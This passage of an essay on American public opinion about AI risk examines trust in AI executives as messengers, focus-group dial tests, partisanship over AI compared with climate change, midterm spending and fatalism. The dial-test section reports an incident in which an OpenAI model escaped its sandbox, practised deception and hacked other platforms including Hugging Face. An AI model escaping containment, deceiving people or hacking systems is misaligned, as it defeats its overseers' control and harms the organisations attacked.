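| Altman | 31% | 18% | 28% | 39% | 31% |
| Musk | 2% | 34% | 47% | 42% | 30% |

Amodei rates best among people who have a view of him but worst among the young people in the other poll, probably because of the answer format. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 69% of the young people said they didn't trust Altman and 70% said so of Musk. Another 31% and 30% did trust them, which brings each total to exactly 100%, so the published results seem not to include a "don't know" option. Young people who had never heard of Amodei were presumably counted as distrusting him.

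Based on the table, half of a campaigner's audience won't know who Amodei is, apart from his job title, when they hear him quoted. Almost everyone has heard of Musk, but his name will put off more people than it attracts. Views of him vary with the date and the question. Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 42% of registered voters viewed him favourably and 48% unfavourably in June, compared with 47% and 45% a year earlier. Slingshot's respondents judged Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, largely by how they already felt about Musk, and they might judge his warnings the same way.

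None of these polls covered Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist whose warnings have been as stark as any executive's. He would make a useful comparison because he has the expertise but doesn't run a company. Lack of fame may be a problem for most scientists, though. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* notes that Americans tend to think well of science but often can't name a single living scientist.

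### Believing the warning without trusting the man

A poll about trust in AI leaders measures at least two things, whether people believe what a leader says and whether they trust him to handle the danger well, and the answers can differ. Slingshot played its respondents Musk's claim that the danger of AI is much greater than that of nuclear warheads, then asked whether they trusted him to manage the risks. Many found the warning persuasive, but most didn't trust him to manage the risks. Several pointed out, without being asked, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it.

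People who believe Musk's warnings about AI but don't trust him to control it have a stronger reason to want safety rules than people who trust him completely. They need somebody else to control the danger, while people who trust him may conclude that he will manage it. The survey by Bullock and colleagues is consistent with this, since people who trusted AI companies less were somewhat more in favour of slowing AI development.

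Distrust can also undermine a warning. A listener who thinks Musk invented the danger to sell shares has no reason to want a rule against it, and one who accepts the warning may still resent an executive for requesting the rule. Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found that voters think, by 54% to 15%, that technology executives should stay out of politics entirely. A chief executive enters politics when he asks Congress for a law, though not when he only describes a danger in his own product.

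This suggests that campaigners should cite technology leaders as witnesses to the danger but avoid presenting them as the people who should decide how to respond. No experiment has tested that advice directly.

### The dial tests of July and August 2026

The most direct evidence about AI leaders as messengers comes from Engagious's focus group dial tests. Each participant turns a small dial, typically from 0 to 100, to show how they feel about a message as they watch or listen to it. Software averages each group's dial readings every second and plots them as a line, so researchers can see the exact phrase at which, say, conservative men stopped agreeing. Afterwards, a moderator usually asks participants why they turned their dials.

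Engagious tested its messages on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, it used a script that gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Some participants seem to have heard the talk of future catastrophe as scaremongering.

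For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious dropped the three men and instead told the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system. The model had also practised deception and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says the dangers no longer seemed implausible.

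A plausible reason for this result is that listeners can draw their own conclusions from something an AI system has already done, as long as they believe it happened. Hearing that three executives are worried persuades them only if they trust the executives. A story about a company losing control of its own product also fits the views of people who already distrust big technology companies.

However, the comparison can't show that the leaders were the problem, because the second script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, which prompted people to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. In the meantime, more details of the Hugging Face incident had come out, which may have made some participants readier to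 worry.

Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and its summary omits the group sizes and dial scores. Focus groups usually have about ten people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point dial, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of ten would be about 22 points. Groups that small could miss a large real effect or show a large difference by chance.

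The summary also leaves out who paid for the work. Its labels for the two scripts, "pro-safety" and "opposition", suggest a client who wants regulation. Such a client would want to know which messages work, so the choice of winner is probably honest. But the same people wrote the losing arguments and may have written them less well.

A better test would randomly assign people to a script with the leaders' warnings, the incident, both or neither. It could show whether the warnings have any further effect on people who have heard about the incident. They might, since people who know about the Hugging Face attack could find Altman's fears more believable.

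The conservative reaction is odd because by 2026 Republicans trusted AI companies more than Democrats did, and one would expect people who trust a company to believe its chief executive. In the annual Axios Harris poll of company reputations, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). In Laughlin's figures for April, net trust in leading AI brands was about 18 points among Republicans and 7 among Democrats. Republicans may trust these companies because the products work well for them, and a warning of catastrophe doesn't match that experience. They may also hear the warning as a case for federal regulation. Engagious found that conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea even when they accepted particular rules.

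### Experiments that change only the source

Toscano and Stone, who work with the Institute for Family Studies, a group opposed to blocking state AI laws, showed American voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment. Agreement was 44% for Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man, 38% for Altman's statement about the gains from faster scientific progress, and 32% for the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. These figures reflect the appeal of the words alone. If another randomly chosen group had seen the same quotations with the names attached, the differences would have shown how much each name raised or lowered agreement.

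*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI that varied the message's source. It analysed answers from 2,142 Americans, randomly assigned to four message groups and a control group that read nothing. The positive message was that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by far more alongside other policies. The negative message was that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half the readers of each message were told that it came from a scientist or a scientific study, and half that it came from a news article.

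Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The positive message made beliefs about AI and the environment 21 points more positive, and the negative message made them 29 points more negative. The messages had smaller effects on support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which was 42 in the control group. The negative message raised support by 5.4 points, and the positive message lowered it by 4.2.

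The paper's abstract says without qualification that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.069 on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction and so is easier to pass than a two-sided test. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. A fall is still more likely than not, which would fit the finding that people who trust AI products want fewer restrictions on them.

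Who delivered the message made almost no difference. The one exception among more than a dozen outcomes was a question about AI-enabled refrigerators, where the positive message worked better when it came from a scientist (by 9 points, p = 0.036). With so many outcomes, chance alone would produce about one such result.

The source of a message may still affect support for regulation. The negative message raised support by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist, compared with 5.4 points for both sources combined, so the scientist may have had a small advantage. The margin of error for a comparison between two sources is about 6 points, or 0.13 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. The manipulation was also mild, since only a few words changed and a news article about research is a fairly reliable source. Neither source had anything to gain from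 AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about messengers such as Altman or Musk.

Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on household heating with a similar result. It varied the knowledge and trustworthiness of four kinds of messenger and found that the content of the message mattered but the messenger didn't.

A Chinese experiment comes closer to the question about company leaders. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes data from 635 adults, collected online in April 2026. Each person spent 40 seconds looking at an invented post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a visible or an invisible risk of AI. The post came from one of six sources:

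- an AI system
- scientists
- the government
- AI companies
- traditional media
- "key opinion leaders" on science, the Chinese term for influencers with a large following.

Zhang measured trust in AI and in science before and after the post, along with fear of AI and how credible people found the information. The data can be used to test whether people believe a warning from an AI company more than one from a scientist, but the accompanying description gives no results. The survey had no questions about rules for AI. With only about 106 readers per source, the margin of error for comparing two sources is about 0.27 standard deviations, twice as wide as in the American experiment.

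### Fame and expertise

Many climate scientists worry that they will lose credibility if they call for policies. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 of them, cites evidence that they generally don't, particularly if the measure is widely accepted, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. They did lose credibility over some more contentious proposals. For AI, this implies that a scientist would risk little credibility by calling for safety testing, which most people already support, and might risk more by calling for a ban.

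Motives matter for scientists too. *There is not one public* reports that in a 2016 Pew survey, only 23% of Americans thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. It also cites research in which the public was more willing to let scientists influence policy when it believed they were acting in the public interest. People may therefore also doubt the motives of a university professor who warns about AI, especially if he advises an AI company.

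Celebrities mainly bring attention. In February 2016 the actor Leonardo DiCaprio spoke about climate change while accepting an Oscar. *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy* (Leas et al., 2016) found that tweets about climate change rose more than sevenfold that day and that Google searches more than tripled. Those numbers don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. An unknown person with the right story can get attention on that scale too, as Jacob Coxon did when his resignation posts reached more than 100 million people.

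No experiment on AI warnings appears to have separated the effect of a messenger's fame from the effect of their expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, by the technologist Bill Joy, or by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, or an article that didn't mention existential risk. The three authors' passages were different, so differences in readers' reactions could come from the author or the argument. Zhang's comparison of scientists with science influencers comes closer, but audiences presumably think science influencers know something about science.

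A proper test would show separate groups the same warning, attributed to a famous AI scientist such as Hinton, an unknown AI scientist, a film star, or an ordinary member of the public. Adding an AI company's chief executive would show the effect of having a stake in the product. With about 800 people per version, the margin of error for a comparison between two speakers would be roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The survey would take each person ten minutes, and a pollster could run it in a week. Surprisingly, no campaign seems to have published one.

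### The call for a slowdown

In September 2026 several leaders went from warning about AI to asking for action. Amodei's essay called for companies to slow down and for governments to oversee them, and two of his main rivals, Altman and Musk, responded favourably. If warnings are more persuasive when they go against the speaker's interest, this should have been unusually persuasive, because competitors rarely agree in public that their industry should slow down.

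Even so, it didn't win over Karpf, who agreed about the danger but distrusted the man describing it, or President Trump, who dismissed the danger.

In a Quinnipiac poll released at the end of that month, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet 47% wanted those companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Together these make 77%, so at least 51% of Americans (74 + 77 − 100) must both distrust the leaders and want a slowdown or a stop. Distrust of the messengers did not keep these people from agreeing with the message, and may have been part of the reason they agreed.

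They probably didn't get the idea from Amodei, though. In May, 71% of YouGov's respondents had already said AI was advancing too fast. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) found little strong evidence that earlier warnings by authority figures had increased public interest in regulating AI, although those warnings dominated news coverage after ChatGPT's release. The leaders' call may have influenced politicians in Washington more than the public, since it is harder to describe a slowdown as hostile to business when the businesses have asked for one.

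Amodei's proposals suit this public better than a promise of self-restraint would, because they put outsiders in charge of checking the companies. The federal government would be an awkward choice for that role, though. In a May Morning Consult poll, people who said AI companies could not be trusted to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who said they could by 14 percentage points. For the federal government, the gap was 28 points.

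## Backlash and party division

Within weeks of the September 2026 warnings, President Trump was calling the fear of extinction a hoax. Campaigners for safety rules might call that a backlash, but people use the word for several outcomes, each of which needs a different response.

### Four outcomes that people call backlash

A warning about AI may leave people less worried than before. It may change opinion in only one party. It may discredit its senders, so that the audience trusts their next warning less. It may also provoke organised opposition, as when companies pay for advertisements against a rule that would cost them money.

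A national average can hide how a message affects each party. The invented example below assumes equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and the figures are the shares who support mandatory safety testing.

| Result of the campaign | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Persuades both parties | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Persuades only Democrats | 80% | 60% | 70% |
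| Drives the parties apart | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Moves both the wrong way | 65% | 55% | 60% |

Persuading only Democrats raises national support as much as persuading everyone, but it doubles the gap between the parties. A campaign that moves the parties in opposite directions leaves the average unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at the average would report that the campaign had no effect.

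### Whether warnings push people the other way

*Nudges in a post-truth world* describes an experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler that contributed a lot to the fear that persuasion hardens opponents' views. Participants read mock news articles containing a real quotation in which President George W. Bush implied that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Some articles also included an official report's finding that he had none. Conservatives who read this correction believed more strongly that Hussein had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. Researchers call this a backfire effect.

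The finding that corrections can backfire has not held up well. *Processing political misinformation* recounts that Nyhan and Reifler found a backfire effect among conservatives in 2005, but when they repeated the test in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives too. They suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the Iraq war. The paper's own two experiments also found no backfire, since people believed false claims less after reading an explanation. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) tried and failed to reproduce an earlier result in which correcting vaccine myths had strengthened belief in them.

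Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested for backlash where theory most strongly predicts it. They found none in three large survey experiments, two with online workers and one with a nationally representative sample. On average, people moved towards the information they read, even when it contradicted what they already thought.

Climate messages are a partial exception. Some studies report boomerang effects, usually stronger right-wing opposition to climate action. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, found signs of a different one, in which a message lowered left-wing participants' intentions to act. It also gives reasons to doubt such results, since many studies rely on a single question, which is a noisy measure, and participants who guess a study's purpose may answer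 accordingly.

A warning about AI is therefore unlikely to make the average listener less worried. This fits the research on fear appeals, where even messages that cast doubt on the remedy they proposed moved people slightly towards it. But in most of these experiments, no politician told participants what to think of the message.

Persuasion may not divide the parties much by itself either. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016), which drew on 20 survey experiments, found that persuasion has small, positive, lasting effects that are similar in size across different kinds of people. If that is right, a warning about AI should move Democrats and Republicans about equally, and campaigners would have to look for another cause of party division.

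### How an issue becomes partisan

Most voters have no time to study AI policy, so those who trust a party can save effort by adopting its position. Political scientists call the signal these voters rely on a party cue.

Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed how strong these cues can be in *Party over Policy*. He gave liberal and conservative students a description of either a generous or a harsh welfare programme. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the harsh one. When he told them which party supported the programme, they followed their own party almost regardless of its content, and most denied that the label had influenced them.

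Party leaders can unite opinion as well as divide it. Stöhr (2024), in *Behavioral Economics and Climate Policies*, cites research showing that people see climate change as a greater threat in countries whose parties agree more about the environment. This is only a correlation, and parties may agree because their voters already do.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different mechanism, called cultural cognition. He argued that people judge evidence about risk partly by whether accepting it would set them at odds with their group. A rancher whose friends all think climate change is exaggerated gains nothing personally from believing otherwise, since his opinion won't alter the climate, but he could lose his friends.

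Kahan and colleagues (2012) used a sample of about 1,500 Americans to test whether people doubt climate change because they don't understand the science. If so, people who knew more science and were better with numbers should have agreed with one another more, but they disagreed more. In a later experiment, Kahan gave people a table of results and asked what it showed. People who were good with numbers usually read the table correctly when it was about a skin cream. When the same numbers were about gun control, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics.

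Critics have challenged this work in three ways. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the gun control experiment in a preregistered study and did not find that people who were better with numbers were more biased. Sander van der Linden argued that the theory is partly circular, because Kahan measured people's cultural worldview with questions that resemble political opinions. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) made the most general objection, that two people who both want the truth will still draw different conclusions from the same report if one trusts its source and the other doesn't. Researchers can't easily use a survey to tell this apart from a wish to protect one's identity.

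How campaigners should respond depends on why Republicans reject a warning about AI. If they are protecting their political identity, better evidence won't help, and campaigners have to show that safety rules fit Republican values. If they distrust the source, campaigners need one they trust. A prominent Republican who supports the rules should help in either case.

### Climate change as a precedent

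Americans' opinions on climate change were not divided by party at first. The Gallup figures below give the approximate share of each party who said the effects of global warming had already begun.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about half | about half | almost none |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2021 | 82% | 29% | 53 points |

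Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011) analysed the polls from 2001 to 2010 and also found that more educated Democrats were more concerned about global warming than less educated ones, but found no such increase among Republicans. Kahan's theory predicts this pattern, but it could also arise if Democrats and Republicans trust different experts.

Politicians had agreed at first too. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. As late as 2008 the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, proposed to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. In 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to do this. Oil, coal and car companies had been paying for a campaign against emission limits since 1989.

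Robert Brulle and colleagues (2012) compared several possible causes of the rise and fall in public concern about climate change. Politicians' statements and the economy had large effects, scientific information had very little, and extreme weather had no detectable effect. Republicans may have been reacting to Democrats rather than following their own leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that news reports on climate change carried far more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican scepticism grew in response to the Democrats. On this account, a cause can lose support in one party just because the other party promotes it loudly.

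### Whether AI is following climate change

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the strongest evidence of a growing political divide. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned that AI would end humanity (45% to 42%). By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more likely to be concerned (61% to 44%).

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 19-point rise among liberals. If each poll included 300 liberals, the margin of error on their change would be about 8 points. The one-point fall among conservatives is indistinguishable from zero.

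Liberals moved and conservatives stayed put, so this was not the kind of backlash in which people move against the message. Climate opinion has gone through a similar phase. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat rose from 58% to 78% in the decade to 2022, while the Republican share went from 22% to 23%. But Republicans had already turned away from the climate issue by then, and conservatives have not turned away from AI risk.

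Two numbers three years apart can't show when or why liberals changed their views. They may have responded to scientists' warnings or to technology executives allying with a president they dislike. Some people may also have started or stopped calling themselves liberal.

In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll conducted 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

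The size of the gap depends on the harm. In a survey from February and March, YouGov asked about the effects of technology in general.

| Concern about technology's effect | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 75% | 39% |
| Discrimination | 70% | 44% |
| Economic inequality | 70% | 44% |
| Ending the human race | 46% | 37% |
| Moral values | 63% | 75% |

The parties were less divided over extinction than over the environment, discrimination or inequality. Campaigners who warn about bias or electricity use because these seem more down to earth than extinction may be choosing a more partisan subject.

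Other evidence suggests that AI remains much less partisan than climate change. Walter and colleagues, whose panel also rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists, combined 13 ratings of scientists into one score from 1 to 5. Liberals scored climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. For AI scientists, the difference fell from 0.48 in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists but only 2% for AI scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and also concluded that AI was not a polarised issue.

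These results don't contradict YouGov's. Walter and colleagues finished earlier, in February 2025, and their results concern opinions of AI scientists. A conservative can think as highly of those scientists as a liberal does and still worry less about extinction. The public's view of the scientists may also be a poor guide to its view of AI, because companies have been far more visible in the field than universities.

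Support for specific rules crosses party lines more clearly. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and a smaller majority of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. It also reports that the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a measure, opposed by 17 Republican governors, that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

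*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican officials were less supportive of AI regulation than Democrats in both 2022 and 2023, but that by 2023 a majority of Republican officials supported it and the gap seemed to be narrowing.

Agreement on rules may not last, however. The Senate's 1997 vote on climate treaties was even more lopsided than its vote on state AI laws, yet the parties later divided over climate policy. Voters who agree about a rule can also split over the politicians who propose it, and the party label may then matter more to them than the rule's contents, as it did for Cohen's students.

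### Competing frames

*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Dennis Chong and James Druckman, 2007) studied how people respond when they hear both sides of an argument, as they do in a political campaign. Chong and Druckman first had people rate how persuasive various arguments were, such as those for limiting a city's growth to protect open space or allowing it to help the economy. They then randomly assigned other people to different combinations of the strong and weak arguments.

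Strong arguments had more effect than weak ones, even when people saw the weak ones more often. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving people close to where their own values would have put them. Some weak arguments backfired, and people who saw one next to a strong opposing argument moved away from the weak argument's side. This backlash happened because the argument was bad, not because the listeners were stubborn. In later work, Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separated the messages, people tended to follow whichever they had heard last.

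For AI, the strength of the arguments against safety rules therefore matters as much as the strength of the warnings. Four arguments are common.

**Losing to China.** Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if they might let China take the lead. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach and 2 in 10 chose moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

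Neither poll shows how much the argument changes people's views, because neither included a version of the question that left out China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative advocacy group, came closer in an older poll. The group asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China leading the world in AI, and asked again. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. In the same poll, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, so the argument may reduce support for a treaty more than support for domestic rules.

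Opponents also say that rules will slow innovation and raise prices. People can accept this argument without distrusting scientists, so it appeals to those who think AI is both useful and risky.

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. People use it to try to discredit a speaker without making any claim about a particular rule. Predicting dates that turn out wrong, or saying that death is certain, makes the label easier to apply.

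**Regulatory capture** happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Opponents of safety rules use the phrase to express their suspicion that AI companies want rules to keep out smaller rivals. Someone who shares this suspicion can still believe AI is dangerous, so they might oppose a rule that Anthropic supports but want a tougher one written by somebody else.

No published experiment appears to have tested how much "doomer" or "regulatory capture" reduces support for AI safety rules.

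### Support after hearing both sides

The fullest test of how support holds up against opposing arguments is *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults that the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025. The survey described a proposal to require AI programs to pass a government-approved test before anyone can use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Respondents then judged five arguments for the proposal and five against it, alternating between the two sides and ending with an argument against. Experts from each side had reviewed the material, according to *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a summary of the survey.

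A majority found every opposing argument convincing.

| Argument against testing | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bureaucrats would put their own bias into the tests | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| The private sector can move faster than government | 64% | 69% | 60% |
| Companies are already legally liable for harm | 62% | 66% | 60% |
| Caution will hurt innovation and raise prices | 60% | 65% | 57% |
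| The market will make companies fix problems | 59% | 66% | 54% |

The arguments in favour convinced more people, between 77% and 84%. After hearing all ten arguments, 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Since 69% found the argument about biased bureaucrats convincing, at least 48% of respondents (69 + 79 − 100) must have found it convincing and still favoured the tests.

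Support was lowest among independents, at 63%. They had heard less about AI than supporters of either party and found the arguments on both sides less convincing. Two similar proposals had almost as much support overall. Audits of AI programs already in use had 78% support, and a requirement to tell the government how a program was trained had 74%.

This is good evidence that support for testing survives a fair debate, but the survey has limits. Respondents answered only after hearing the arguments, so it can't show how much support the opposing side removed. The proposal concerned unfair or faulty decisions, not extinction or a pause. The debate over domestic rules left out China, and respondents were not told which party supported or opposed the rules. The obvious next experiment is to add party labels, since the students in Cohen's study ignored a policy's content only after they learned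 who supported it.

Forced-choice questions asked by the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, support the same conclusion. Respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred even a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that most of the AI policies tested won support from both parties in every battleground surveyed. The surveyors had picked policies that already had such support in earlier national surveys, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

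### The money in the 2026 midterms

Organised opposition to AI safety rules began in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it started with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

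A rival network, Public First, formed months later to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on the condition that none of the money went to elections. The side that wanted rules spent more in the early contests, with nearly $28 million spent by June compared with the other side's $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

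In a Democratic primary in New York, the Leading the Future network spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and the Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result shows little about what voters thought of safety rules.

Leading the Future was more cautious after that. Sledge calculated in late October that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. The largest such amount was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency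 groups put into competitive races went to losing candidates.

Industry money may therefore have discredited the candidates it was meant to help, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) suggests that the money also made AI a more visible issue. But Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Republicans without AI money lost too, so it is impossible to know how Graham would have done without the $4.8 million.

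The election also tied criticism of the AI industry more closely to one party. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted messages about holding technology companies to account in 136 races. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech. The group openly wants Democrats to win and may have counted generously. Most of the advertisements it counted were about living costs, data centres and corruption, though some warned of AI's dangers.

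Politicians have divided by party over data centres before other AI questions. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes Newsweek's scores for every member of Congress, from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Scores on other AI questions were largely mixed across the parties. Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

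If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, Republican voters could start at this point to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Some of the safety money went towards preventing that. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republicans in Congress it saw as supporting AI safeguards (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). It also advertised for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, citing his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. Republican voters are more likely to take cues from such politicians than from Bores or Andrews, but in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

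## Resignation, low priority and the step to action

Very few Americans treated AI as a voting issue in 2026, even among those who thought it was likely to cause human extinction. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two.

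That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly 1 in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 1 in 18 ranked AI highly. The published figures are rounded, so this small difference may not be real. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction was likely, and presumably had jobs or something else in mind.

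### Five explanations

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Fatalism: the outcome will come whatever anyone does | People who expect extinction see rules as pointless and support them less |
| Easy agreement: calling extinction likely costs a respondent nothing | The answer has little connection with people's other opinions |
| Distance: the danger seems far away | People rank AI higher if they expect harm soon or have already felt it |
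| More pressing concerns | AI ranks low mainly when people have to choose between issues |
| No visible way to act | People act when someone offers them a concrete step, such as a ballot measure |

Several of these explanations could be true, each for different people. Campaigners need to know which is most common because the remedies differ. A fatalist needs to hear how a rule could work, while a voter worried about rent needs a reason to name AI as one of her two priorities.

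### Measuring fatalism

Fatalism is stronger than pessimism because it includes the belief that nothing can prevent the bad outcome. A patient who thinks her illness will kill her unless she has surgery is a pessimist, but she still books the surgery. A fatalist doesn't book it because she thinks she will die either way.

Researchers usually measure fatalism by asking people how far they agree with a statement, for example that climate change is unstoppable. It would be more exact to ask people to estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without strict rules. The table shows three invented people who give the same estimate for a world without rules.

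| | Chance of catastrophe without strict rules | Chance with strict rules | Chance that governments adopt them | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalist | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Cynic about governments | 60% | 10% | 4% | 58% |
| Optimist about governments | 60% | 10% | 50% | 35% |

Fatalists and cynics will give almost the same answer to a poll that asks only how likely a catastrophe is. But cynics, unlike fatalists, think rules would prevent most of the danger, and a campaigner could win them over by showing that a bill might pass. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience only how high the risk is if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

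Climate researchers have studied such beliefs for longer. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. Fatalists and cynics could both agree with that statement, so the figure doesn't separate them. In *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith looked at fatalism more directly. People in their cross-national data who thought nobody could stop climate change were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to limit it.

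Other kinds of pessimism seem to go with more action. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, found that Americans who doubted that humans would do enough tended to support climate policy more, while those who thought the outcome was up to God or nature tended to support it less. Both studies report correlations, so people who have already decided not to act may adopt fatalism as an excuse.

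Polls have mostly measured fatalism about AI indirectly. SmarterArticles cites an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control. Someone who expects this may still think a law could stop companies from building such a system. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 57% of Americans felt the world was moving too fast for them to keep up, and 79% worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries. People who worry about the lack of a plan presumably think a plan would help.

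Polls on AI rules are also evidence against widespread fatalism. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. At least 59% (73 + 86 − 100) held both views, or at least four-fifths of those who were concerned. Bullock and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more in favor of slowing it down, the opposite of what we would expect if they were fatalistic. However, a fatalist can tell an interviewer that she supports standards without giving anything up, and some people may want standards because of scams or lost jobs, without expecting them to prevent extinction.

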